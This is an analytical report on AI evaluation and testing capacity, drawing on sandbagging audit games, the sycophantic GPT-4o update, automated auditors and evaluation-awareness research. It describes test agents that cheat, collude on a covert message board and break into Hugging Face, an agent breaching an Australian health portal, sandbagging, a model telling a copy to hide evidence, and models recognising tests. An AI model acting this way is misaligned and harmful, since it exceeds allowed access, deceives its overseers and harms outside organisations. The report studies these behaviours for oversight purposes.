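In real evaluations, nobody knows how many defects there were to find. Researchers can get round this by planting the defects themselves. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic assigned one team to hide sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do, and another to find it. A model that sandbags on a test of dangerous abilities could reach the public with too few safeguards.

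The first team, of three or four people, trained five models. Two sandbagged, doing worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless. The second team, of similar size, had to identify the sandbagging models. To make this harder, the first team gave some models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, which looked suspicious but didn't affect their scores.

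In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours, or four people working for a week. They could question the models, read their answers and examine their internal activity, but could not retrain them. They classified one of the five models correctly, missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three harmless models.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question brought out its full ability, and the auditors used this method to identify the one they had missed. They still classified only two of the five models correctly. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a jump in a model's score did not prove that it had been sandbagging.

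The extra success seems to have come more from deeper access than from extra hours. After the game, the two teams worked together, without the time limit, on methods the auditors had not tried, and found no strong evidence that those methods would have won the game. For this kind of defect, a developer might gain very little by giving evaluators twice as long if it did not let them train the model.

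However, this was one team judging five models. Even if the five results were independent, two correct answers would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. A more skilled team might have won in the first phase. The second phase also added both time and access, so the game's results don't cleanly separate their effects. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a single team allows no statistical guarantees. They add that models deliberately trained to sandbag may be harder to catch than models that learn to sandbag by accident, or easier to correct than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

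According to Taylor and colleagues, earlier blinded games of this kind, such as one by Marks and colleagues, did not include harmless models designed to draw false alarms. Most oddities that real evaluators find are harmless, but each one takes time to investigate. If evaluators lack that time and report every oddity instead, the developer may start to ignore their reports.

### The update that users liked

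The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter its users, got past every stage of OpenAI's review. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. Researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. But updates did not have to pass a test for any of these problems, and some of the expert testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style.

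OpenAI's small trial with users had looked good, and a larger one would not have helped, because people often enjoy flattery. It would have measured more precisely how much users liked the model, which would have strengthened the case for launching it.

OpenAI finished launching the update on Friday 25 April, although some experts felt vaguely uneasy about it. The company later said that launching it was the wrong decision. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as it should. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

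The sycophancy became obvious after two days of public use, so it can't have been very rare. A small set of suitable questions would probably have exposed it, and the company has since added tests for sycophancy to its review. It also said it would block a launch over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trial looked good.

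### A break-in during a test

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 began as an evaluation. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. On 8 July, it started experiments that launched tens of thousands of AI agents, which were supposed to work in complete isolation from one another. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that METR and Apollo Research had evaluated, and others on a model that OpenAI used only internally.

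The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Many of the agents had exercises that a mistake had made impossible to solve as intended. These agents started looking for ways to cheat, discovered one another and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, which they wrongly believed would check how they had reached their answers.

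The attack began on 11 July and wound down the next day. OpenAI may have missed earlier signs. Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (2026) describes agents running a covert message board since early May without the company's knowledge. Foretellix wrote this before OpenAI published its full report, so it is less certain than the account of July.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from the company. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The original plan allowed only two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more complete data on those visits. On the third visit, they learned that they had mistaken an agent's name, which appeared throughout the messages, for a phase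 of a project.

Even then, they covered little more than a week of activity. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

### Could a test before release have caught it?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only at that last stage. Apollo gives three reasons why this is too limited:

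- Some of the worst failures may happen while a developer is using a model internally, long before its release.
- Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it. An evaluator who has only the model can't check these.
- Models may recognise a test and behave differently. In May 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reported that Meta's Muse Spark did this more often than any model it had tested before.

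METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that agents used inside an AI company might sabotage research or copy themselves out of its control, and that tests before release do little to prevent theft of the model or misuse by the company's own staff.

Apollo is clearly right about timing. Testing an internal model shortly before its release couldn't have prevented an attack in July, because the model still hasn't been released. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion, since it announced its own embedded project at OpenAI seven weeks later, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting Apollo.

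Tests of one model can still warn of problems in the next. On 26 June, less than two weeks before the experiments began, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol whose result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. In its June progress report, METR (2026) had also written that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. This fairly describes what the agents did in July, but the report did not predict that hundreds of them would cooperate or attack another company.

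Apollo's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was more reassuring, finding no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. The July break-in doesn't disprove this, because Apollo was looking for models that secretly work against their developers, while the agents in the break-in were mostly trying to get a passing score. The other models may also have carried the same risk. But anyone who took the result to mean the model was generally safe would have been misled.

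Evaluators also usually test one agent at a time. Wijk and colleagues found that a group of agents reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own exercises to get information for the others. A longer test of a single agent would not have revealed this, even if run on an early checkpoint.

Apollo Research wants outsiders to study the whole training process so they can catch such problems sooner. It says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning continues. Evaluators who see only the finished model can't observe that trend, which seems relevant to agents that broke into a company to learn about a scorer. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can, but argues that outside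 evaluators can build expertise on scheming and use it at several companies.

### When testing does the harm

The Hugging Face attack also shows that testing can cause harm. OpenAI disclosed in its notice on third-party cyber evaluations that two outside partners had separate incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Evaluators often lower a model's safeguards on purpose to see what it can do without them.

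More testing can therefore increase this risk. Suppose each run of a hacking test has a 1 in 50,000 chance of ending in an escape. The chance of at least one escape is then 2% over 1,000 independent runs and 63% over 50,000. It could be higher still if agents help one another. A developer that pays for more runs, but not for more people to check the exercises and secure the environment, may learn more about its models while putting everyone else at greater risk. In July, checking for impossible exercises beforehand might have removed much of the agents' reason to cheat, though Wijk and colleagues note that such exercises aren't always easy to identify.

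### Four causes of a miss

Testers can miss a defect because they test too little, use the wrong test or test too late. A developer can also fail to act on a warning. Most of the misses above had more than one cause.

| Miss | Too little testing | Wrong test | Testing too late | Warning not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent's two security flaws | Possibly | Possibly | Yes: CAISI red-teamed the product after release | No sign of one |
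| GPT-4o update | Probably not | Yes: nothing measured sycophancy | No | Yes: testers' unease |
| Hugging Face break-in | Unclear | Yes: tests did not cover large groups of agents | Yes, for any test that waited for the final checkpoint | Partly: general warnings about cheating |

The last entry is a matter of judgement. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called it an open secret that AI developers had long expected an incident like this. OpenAI had taken some precautions, since it meant to isolate the agents. A general expectation of trouble is also harder to act on than a report of a particular fault.

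**Too little testing** is the cause that more people and time would address most directly, yet none of these misses clearly resulted from it. Apollo ran out of time with Opus 4.6, though nobody has shown that it missed a defect as a result. Shortages may still do harm that is hard to prove. After an incident, a developer can discover that it had no test for sycophancy, but it can rarely show that another week of an existing test would have found the fault.

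When a developer is using the **wrong test**, it matters how they spend the money. Running the same GPT-4o tests twice as often would have achieved almost nothing, but hiring someone to turn the existing research on emotional reliance into a test might have prevented the launch. A second evaluator with different methods could help for the same reason.

**Testing happens too late** mainly because developers don't give outside teams earlier access. A larger team would still test too late if it received only the final checkpoint. But earlier access requires more people, because they have to follow months of training instead of testing for a few days.

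If a developer **does not act on a warning**, it needs to give its testers more authority. Extra capacity could still have helped with GPT-4o, because OpenAI had only its testers' unease to weigh against good results. If those testers had been able to spend a few days measuring what bothered them, they could have given the company a number. OpenAI might still have launched the model, but it would have known more about it.

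A developer that responded to these misses only by enlarging its existing test team would therefore be addressing the cause with the least evidence. But this is weak support for cutting the team, because a smaller team would have fewer people to notice what the tests leave out, as OpenAI's experts did when the test results looked good.

### A chosen sample

These cases were not chosen at random. OpenAI itself published the account of ChatGPT Agent, after making repairs, and it reviews and approves what outside assessors publish about their work. A developer has more reason to announce a flaw that it fixed in a day than one that it could not fix, especially since telling attackers about an unfixed flaw could be dangerous.

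Investigators may also hold back without being asked. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders into future investigations, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

The known misses are also a selected sample, but selected in a different way: most were too visible to keep private. Millions of people use ChatGPT, and Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it. A model that gives slightly worse medical advice to a small group of patients might never attract attention. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If that allegation is even roughly right, outsiders have studied only a small share of the incidents in detail.

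Even a complete list of the flaws a test team found would not show what the team adds, because someone else might have found the same flaws. Suppose outside testers report 12 vulnerabilities. If the developer's own staff would have found eight of them before release, dropping the outside testers would leave four more in the released system. If the staff would have found none, all 12 would remain. No developer appears to have reported its results with and without a given test team, so nobody outside the companies can tell which case is closer to the truth.

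## Can automated testing make up for fewer people and less time?

When the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days instead of months to test its models, the company pointed to its automated tools. A good argument for relying on them is that a language model can hold hundreds of test conversations at once and repeat them on every checkpoint, so a shorter evaluation period doesn't have to mean less testing.

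Suppose five testers each hold 20 conversations a day with a new model for ten days, or 1,000 in total, while an automated system holds 30,000 in an afternoon. If neither finds a failure, then by the rule of three the testers' results rule out failure rates above 0.3% and the system's results rule out rates above 0.01%. The system's figure assumes that its conversations are independent and that it recognises every failure.

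Automation also makes new tests quicker to build. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduces an auditing tool of that name, describes a test of how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. Researchers spent more than an afternoon building the test by hand, then recreated it with Petri in about 15 minutes. Anthropic also argues that models now have far more possible behaviours than researchers could test manually. If so, a developer without automation would miss defects however many people it hired.

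### How an automated auditor works

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it too. In May 2026, Anthropic handed the tool over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported. A test has five steps:

1. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of a situation to test. In one, an AI system reviewing a hospital patient's case finds a memo saying that managers will shut down systems that favour expensive treatments. The system is able to switch off the managers' monitoring.
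2. An auditor model sets the scene. It writes the tested model's instructions, invents the files and tools, and plays the other people.
3. The tested model responds, and the auditor adapts. If the model refuses a request, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach.
4. A judge model picks out key quotations from the transcript, then scores it on 36 scales, such as deceiving the user or trying to avoid being shut down.
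5. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores, decide which show a real problem, and revise the seeds.

Petri came with 111 seed instructions, which Anthropic tried on 14 models. Five models each used every seed as auditor and scored every conversation as judge, producing 555 conversations and 2,775 scores for each tested model.

### How reliable are the scores?

When the same judge scored a transcript twice, the two scores usually correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some judges were biased. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's GPT-5 models and o4-mini as better behaved than other judges did, and o4-mini generally underrated the severity of worrying transcripts. As an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the model it was testing about 10% of the time.

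Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) give the clearest figures on how well judge models agree with people, in *Bloom*. Bloom is a companion tool that measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. The researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. But the researchers had refined the judges' instructions using these two models, and 40 transcripts is a small sample. A high correlation also doesn't rule out serious errors, because a judge could rank nearly every transcript correctly and still miss the one that shows a subtle new kind of harm.

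Planting defects gives a better idea of how many the tools miss. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, both describe agents that search for behaviours researchers have hidden in a model:

| Automated auditor | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One investigating agent | Find a model's hidden goal | 13% of attempts |
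| Many such agents, with pooled findings | Same | 42% of attempts |
| Agent holding hundreds of conversations | Find ten planted behaviours | 7 of 10 |
| AuditBench agent with ordinary chat | Find the hidden behaviour in each of 56 models | 35.5% of attempts |
| Same agent with Petri's standard seeds | Same | 30.9% of attempts |
| Same agent with the best extra tool | Same | 58.0% of attempts |

Pooling helped less than the number of agents might suggest. Four independent agents that each succeed 13% of the time would be enough for a 43% chance of at least one success. Copies of the same agent probably miss many of the same things, although the pooling step may also have discarded some correct answers.

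The AuditBench agent could make ten guesses per attempt, and one correct guess counted as success. But it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger model might do better. All these behaviours were artificial, and real defects could be easier or harder to find.

Petri's standard seeds changed which behaviours the AuditBench agent found. It identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without Petri. But it identified a hidden behaviour about animal welfare in only 37 attempts, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the seeds mostly cover a narrow set of dramatic situations, such as chances to commit sabotage.

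### Machines against human attackers

Automated attackers often beat people when the target is well defined. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares manual and automated attempts at the same set of challenges. Automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Among the automated attempts, fully automated ones succeeded 76.9% of the time and those that included manual work 63.1%.

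However, only 3% to 5% of participants automated their attacks, and they chose to do so. They may have been better attackers to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit of automation. Participants working by hand also did better on some challenges that required creative reasoning.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compares people with an automated search on 29 shared scenarios, but the comparison would be fairer if both sides had put in the same effort. The people's effort varied between scenarios, and the paper counts a scenario as a human success if any participant succeeded. Against one combination of filter and model, a fixed set of attacks never worked, while the automated search succeeded 56% of the time. A developer that reruns an old list of attacks on every checkpoint could therefore see every attack fail on a system that is easy to break.

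Human-made and machine-made attacks also seem to complement each other. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes an attacking agent that succeeded about three-quarters of the time with either kind alone, and more often with both.

These comparisons measure whether an attacker can produce a harmful result that someone has already defined. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no standard definition of red-team success. A tester who notices a new kind of harm may contribute more than one who breaks the same filter 50 times, but a success rate doesn't reflect that.

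### Automated repair

Automation may help more with fixing problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built a system in which AI agents tried to fix ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received the model's scores on several safety tests. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results.

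The agents reduced all ten problems. For each one, their top-scoring method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further trials worked on larger models. The researchers rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

They also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours per idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic.

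Chen and colleagues caution that this is not a direct comparison. The agents could learn from each result and try again, but the people never saw how their ideas performed. The winning automated method was the best of roughly 150, so luck probably inflated its score. For instance, if 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The researchers add that staff at leading AI companies might have produced better ideas with more time and stronger incentives.

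An agent still cost far less per hour than a human researcher, at about $4 in model use compared with $150 in pay. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, plus the computing power for training, while one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. The true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 also did much of the checking and may have missed tricks that another model or a person would have noticed.

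### Why repair is easier than discovery

The agents started with named problems and ways to measure them. In the earlier equation for escaped defects, they mainly raise the share of known defects that developers fix. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that for a new or rare failure with no test, the agents would have no way to measure improvement.

Sycophancy was one of the ten problems that the agents reduced, so a similar system might have quickly fixed OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update if OpenAI had been measuring sycophancy.

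Automated repair can also make a test less useful for checking a model. In a further experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours they raised its alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. Petri produced both the scores that guided the agents and the final score. A model trained this way could learn to do well in Petri's scenarios without behaving as well elsewhere. The developer would need a different test to detect this, and someone would have to build it.

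*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work, automated research could contain systematic errors that both agents and people miss. The developer would then be confident in a model that was still unsafe.

### Where automation runs short

Most automated audits still depend on people to imagine what could go wrong. Anthropic found in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at varying a human's idea. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed scenarios and reports that most of the time spent on seeds goes into brainstorming possible behaviours. The new scenarios covered collusion between AI agents, six months before OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. But Petri tests one model in a simulated setting, so it might not have revealed what hundreds of real agents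 would do together.

Researchers are also trying to automate part of this search. Anthropic describes a method called abstractive red-teaming, which looks for categories of questions that lead a model to act out of character. This could uncover situations that nobody had listed, but someone still has to define what counts as out of character.

A popular tool can also make different testers' results more alike. If Anthropic and the UK institute ran Petri with the same seeds and the same judge, they would tend to miss the same defects, so the second tester would add little. Meridian Labs' ownership of Petri makes the tool more independent of Anthropic but doesn't reduce this overlap.

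Computing power is another limit. Models can often recognise a simulated test, and *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* reports that steady gains in realism required exponential increases in computing. Using a similar amount of computing for longer audits uncovered more worrying behaviour but made the conversations less realistic. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so an auditor can't quickly run hundreds of tests for them.

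People have to check what automated tools flag. Anthropic's agent found seven of ten planted behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to review. Suppose an automated audit produces 10,000 transcripts, of which 10 show a real defect. An automated judge flags 9 of those and 2% of the harmless ones, about 209 in total. If each takes 20 minutes to check, a reviewer needs about 70 hours. A reviewer with only 20 hours could read 60 of them and would find about three of the real defects, unless the judge's scores put the worst ones first. Doubling the number of automated tests would also double the review time.

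### Which testers become scarcer

Automation can already do much of the work of building simulated environments, running test conversations, repeating them on new checkpoints and sorting the transcripts. It can also try out fixes for problems that have good tests. A developer that loses staff who mainly did this work may be able to replace them with software and test more than before.

Automated testing would be less able to replace people who think of new ways a model could fail, notice that a scenario is unrealistic, or recognise a serious problem in a transcript that the judge scored as harmless. More automated testing increases the demand for these people, because someone has to come up with ideas for each new tool to test and check the results. Extra computing power would therefore do little to relieve METR's shortage of researchers unless its current researchers spend much of their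 time on routine work.

Cutting routine testing jobs could also make experts scarcer in the long run. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* warns that automation may limit opportunities to strengthen the human side of red-teaming. Testers probably learn what normal behaviour looks like partly by reading hundreds of routine transcripts. If software reads nearly all of them, in a few years a developer may have fewer people who can tell when the software is wrong.

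## Which differences between AI and older industries matter most?

Evidence from banks, factories and software companies could overstate the effect of a cut in testing, leading an AI developer to keep testers it could spare, or understate it, leading the developer to cut too deeply. AI differs from these industries in at least six ways that affect how well the evidence applies. No study appears to have measured how much any of them matters, so we can work out only whether each is likely to make the evidence overstate or understate the effect.

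### Harm that nobody reports

Economists could measure what inspectors achieve because injuries and bank failures are recorded whether or not an inspection takes place. There may be no comparable record of harm from an AI model.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports that the agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figure, it got into the non-public part of the service, ran commands there and retrieved internal files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical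 records.

Nobody noticed the breach at the time, and the prime minister said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Documents tabled in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found the message the next afternoon. The email said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but according to Gibson, the company later said the model had retrieved credentials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response.

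OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the Hugging Face attack in July had led it to review earlier runs. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, the breach might still be unknown. The flattery in GPT-4o, by contrast, was obvious after two days. A fault that goes unnoticed for 54 days does 27 times as much harm as one noticed in two, if both do the same harm each day.

AI developers have an advantage over factories in finding past harm. OpenAI could find a June breach in August because it had records of billions of training and evaluation runs, while a factory can't go back and observe last summer's shifts. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports testimony from Anthropic's head of safeguards that the company reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar breaches of Australian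 government websites. But a transcript is useful only if a person or a program reads it, so a developer that cut its monitoring could keep every record and still miss the harm.

There may be many more such incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested the allegations, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the figure is higher than OpenAI has disclosed or outside researchers have found. OpenAI's reported statement does not address the number. The company said that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified,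 and that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected.

If all 80 known incidents came from the billions of runs that OpenAI reviewed, their rate would be below one in 12 million. By the rule of three, a tester would need more than 37 million runs without an incident to rule out a rate that low. No release test includes nearly that many runs, so finding failures this rare depends mostly on monitoring real runs.

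Evidence from older industries probably understates the harm from a cut, because an AI defect that escapes detection can do damage for longer before anyone responds. This inference seems fairly sound for harm to outsiders who don't know that an AI agent was involved, but it is less certain for a chatbot's obvious faults, which users complain about within days.

### Models that recognise a test

In AI, the product itself can behave differently when it is being tested, as people do when someone is checking on them. In one example of people doing this, pollution near part-time air monitors was 1.6% higher on the days when nobody was measuring.

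*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation about 89% of the time. In each family of commercial models, the newest one did best. But the models were answering a direct question, so the results don't show that they would consider it unprompted or act on the answer.

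Evaluators often look for this awareness in a model's written reasoning, which can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An evaluator who counted mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen, when recognition had more than tripled. The institute also had less time with Opus 4.6.

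Deeper access to a model can help evaluators. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that it differed measurably between test prompts and real ones in all six. An evaluator who can see only a model's answers can't look for this difference.

It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Models that mention a test often behave more safely, but experiments that strengthened or weakened this awareness changed behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. Li and colleagues add that a model may behave worse in a test if it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

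Suppose a defect appears in 1% of conversations and testers hold 300. They have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and hides the defect in those, only 30 conversations count, and the chance falls to 26%. The developer could now respond in several ways:

| Testing | Conversations that count | Chance of seeing the defect |
|---|---|---|
| 300 conversations, 90% recognised | 30 | 26% |
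| 150 conversations, 90% recognised | 15 | 14% |
| 600 conversations, 90% recognised | 60 | 45% |
| 300 more realistic conversations, 50% recognised | 150 | 78% |

In this invented case, making the tests more realistic helps far more than doubling their number. Evidence from older industries probably overstates the harm from cutting routine tests that models can recognise as tests, because those tests are less effective than they seem, but it probably understates the harm from cutting the people who make tests realistic.

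### Eleven hours or 270?

Even when testers see everything a model does, they may disagree about what it means. METR tried to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. In others, its interim submissions included code that would reveal the hidden tests.

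| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is over 23 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Extra runs could narrow the intervals, but they couldn't settle whether a model that gets the answer by cheating has shown the ability the test was meant to measure. Settling that requires people with time to read the transcripts and design tasks that are harder to cheat on.

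METR also found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had caught and shared incidents, including the model's attempts to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence, so METR thought the company would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

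Violation counts at nuclear plants are hard to interpret, and counts of problems found in AI models are harder still, because a model may learn to hide its faults and a plant does not. A developer that cut its testers and then saw fewer problems would therefore have even less reason to feel reassured than a nuclear regulator in the same position.

### What Volkswagen did on purpose

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained a "defeat device", software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution until the test ended. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that AI systems can contain an equivalent with three parts: something that distinguishes tests from real use, a concealed change in behaviour, and better results in tests than in real use.

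No number of inspectors repeating the laboratory test would have found the discrepancy. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by measuring emissions on the road, and the US Environmental Protection Agency acted on it in 2015. This is another reason for AI developers to keep evaluators whose methods differ from their own.

People at Volkswagen wrote the software to deceive the regulator, but an AI model can learn a similar pattern without anyone intending it. *AI Deception* (2023) describes a simulation in which researchers tried to remove digital organisms that copied themselves too fast. The survivors copied themselves slowly during the test and quickly the rest of the time, although nobody had programmed them to do this and they had no understanding of the test.

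Other cases are closer to Volkswagen's. In April 2025, Meta submitted a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second, and released a different version to the public. People made that choice, and rules or penalties could discourage it.

Unlike a company that cheats on purpose, a developer whose model has learned to recognise tests may want to uncover the behaviour as much as the regulator does, and can give evaluators the access to do it. But no engineer knows what triggers the behaviour, so investigators can't find the answer in the company's emails. Penalties can push a developer to look harder, but they can't make it remove behaviour it doesn't know about.

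### Quick repairs and permanent releases

The benefit of a workplace inspection in California lasted at least five years. An AI developer would probably lose the benefit of past tests sooner, because each new model or update can introduce behaviour that nobody has checked. Some of the benefit would last, since developers turn old red-team findings into automated tests and rerun them.

On the other hand, a developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct it for everyone at once. OpenAI fixed the two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, while a car maker has to persuade each owner to bring the car in for repair. Evidence from older industries would therefore tend to overstate the harm from a missed AI defect that is easy to notice once the model is in use and does its damage gradually.

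Fast repair prevents much less harm when a defect is hard to notice. If a fault takes 54 days to discover and one day to fix, it can do harm for 55 days. Halving the repair time would shorten that period by half a day, while halving the discovery time would shorten it by 27 days. A developer can't justify having fewer testers by its fast repairs unless it can also find defects quickly.

A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights. It can release a corrected version, but it can't delete the copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone who wants to exploit a defect in the original has a reason to keep it. Testing before release is the last chance to prevent that harm, so evidence from products that companies can recall almost certainly understates the effect of cutting such testing.

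### One defect, every user

An American workplace inspection prevented, on average, 2.4 serious injuries over five years, all at the inspected workplace. A defect in an AI model is present wherever people use that model. If the defect harms one person in every million uses, and people use the model 10 million times a day, it harms ten people a day. Finding it would do more good than many workplace inspections, even if the test that found it were no better than an inspection.

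Harm is also less predictable when many organisations use the same AI model. Suppose 1,000 factories each have a separate 1% chance of a serious fault in any year. About ten will have one, and the number won't change much from year to year. Now suppose 1,000 organisations use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year. The average is still ten affected organisations a year, but a fault affects all 1,000 in about one year out of 100 and none in the rest.

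If a cut doubled these risks, factory accidents would rise from about ten a year to about 20, and the regulator could see the increase within a year or two. The AI developer would most likely see nothing, because there would still be a 98% chance of a year without an incident. It might conclude that the cut had been harmless and make another.

Staged release would help if the first users could see the fault, as with the CrowdStrike update. Developers also benefit from scale, because one round of testing serves every customer. Still, the measured effects of inspecting one workplace almost certainly understate how much a good test of a widely used model can achieve, and how much harm could result without it.

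### Harm before the release test

The Medicare breach happened during training and evaluation of a model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so a larger team of release testers would not have tested it. The model also ran without the full safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products. California alleges that the company deliberately omits or removes such protections while it experiments.

Most product inspection is meant to stop faults from reaching customers. Bank supervision is closer to what AI development needs, because savings banks did their damage through ordinary business and supervisors had to monitor that business as it happened. At an AI developer, the equivalent staff monitor agents during training, check that the agents' environments are secure and decide whether to stop a run.

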